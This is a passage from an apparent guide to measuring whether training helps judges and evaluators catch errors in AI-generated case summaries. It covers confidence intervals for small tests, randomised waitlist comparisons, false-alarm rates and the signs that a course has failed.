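The trainer should report both rates rather than rank people by the difference between them, which would be 73 points for the careful reader and 38 for the suspicious one. That ranking would give the two mistakes equal weight, though their consequences differ. An evaluator who rejects a sound passage may lose ten minutes, while one who misses the account of the receipts may recommend an unsafe arrangement. The trainer should also report which errors people missed and how long they took.

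### Why a short test says little about one person

An evaluator who catches five of the six errors has a detection rate of 83%. That doesn't mean she would catch 83% of similar errors in other files, because six is a small sample. A standard method, the Wilson interval, gives a range of plausible values for her true rate. With p as her score, n as the number of errors and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the range is:

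(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For p = 5/6 and n = 6, this gives 0.70 ± 0.27, or about 44% to 97%, so she might miss anywhere from almost none to more than half of such errors at work.

A trainee can also score well by luck. If she has a 50% chance of catching each error, her chance of catching at least five out of six is 7/64, or about 11%. In a class of 30 people like her, about three would get a score that looks excellent.

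Testing the evaluator on more errors narrows the interval, but slowly. If she caught 50 out of 60, the interval would still run from about 72% to 91%, and at six errors per file the test would take ten files and about ten hours. The calculation also assumes that the errors are independent and typical of those she meets at work, which is doubtful for any small set that a trainer invented.

A short test is therefore useful for feedback, but a judicial college should not use it to certify judges as safe users of AI or to bar them from using it.

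### Comparing groups and testing again

Results from many people can show whether the course works, even though each person's score is uncertain. According to CEPEJ, the European Judicial Training Network asks the same multiple-choice questions at the beginning and end of its courses. Questions in its AI courses have included what "explainable" AI is and which personal data people can share with a chatbot. Others are about participants' opinions. Better answers may show that participants have learned a rule, but not that they would notice an invented quotation. People may also do better the second time because they remember the questions.

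A comparison with untrained people is more informative. Suppose 80 evaluators apply for a course. The organisers randomly choose 40 to train in March, and the other 40 wait until October. In April, both groups take the same test on a file that none of them has seen. With six errors each, the results might be:

- trained group: 168 of 240 errors caught (70%)
- untrained group: 132 of 240 errors caught (55%)

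The difference is 15 percentage points. If all the answers were independent, its 95% confidence interval would run from about 6 to 24 points. But one evaluator's six answers tend to be similar, because some people check more carefully than others. If the correlation between one person's answers is 0.1, each group's 240 answers carry about as much information as 240 ÷ (1 + 5 × 0.1) = 160 independent ones. The interval widens to about 5 to 25 points, which still suggests a real improvement.

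The organisers also have to compare how often each group rejected sound passages. If the trained group rejected 12% and the untrained group 10%, the course has improved people's checking. If the figures were 25% and 10%, it may mostly have made them more suspicious. All six errors come from one file, so testing with a second file would show whether the result depends on the details of Ama's case.

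Both groups should take another test in September, on a new file, before the second group starts the course. If the trained group has fallen to 57% and the untrained group is still at 55%, most of the benefit has gone. The organisers should try to test everyone again, because the people who come back voluntarily may be the keenest. The Judicial College plans to assess both the immediate and the longer-term effects of its training, and CEPEJ also recommends longer follow-up.

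A small bar association may not be able to assign people to the course at random. It could instead compare its trained members with untrained lawyers from a similar area, although any difference in results might then come from existing differences between the groups rather than from the course.

### Signs that a course has failed

Good attendance and favourable feedback can hide a course that has taught people very little. The test results may show:

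- **Higher confidence without better detection.** Before the course, people expect to find 60% of errors and find 55%. Afterwards, they expect to find 85% and find 57%. They may now check less at work because they trust themselves more.
- **More rejections of every kind.** Detection and false alarms have risen by about the same amount.
- **Improvement only on easy errors.** People catch the invented quotation but still miss the spring school report and the one-sided account of the receipts.
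- **Good results only on the practice file.** Trainees have learned the answers for Ama's case and can't apply the checks to another family.
- **A gain that disappears.** After a few months, the trained group does no better than the untrained one.
- **Good results only with plenty of time.** Judges find most errors in an hour but miss them in the 15 minutes they have at work.

In the last case, more lectures won't help because the judges already know how to check. The court has to give them more time or stop using AI summaries for those cases.
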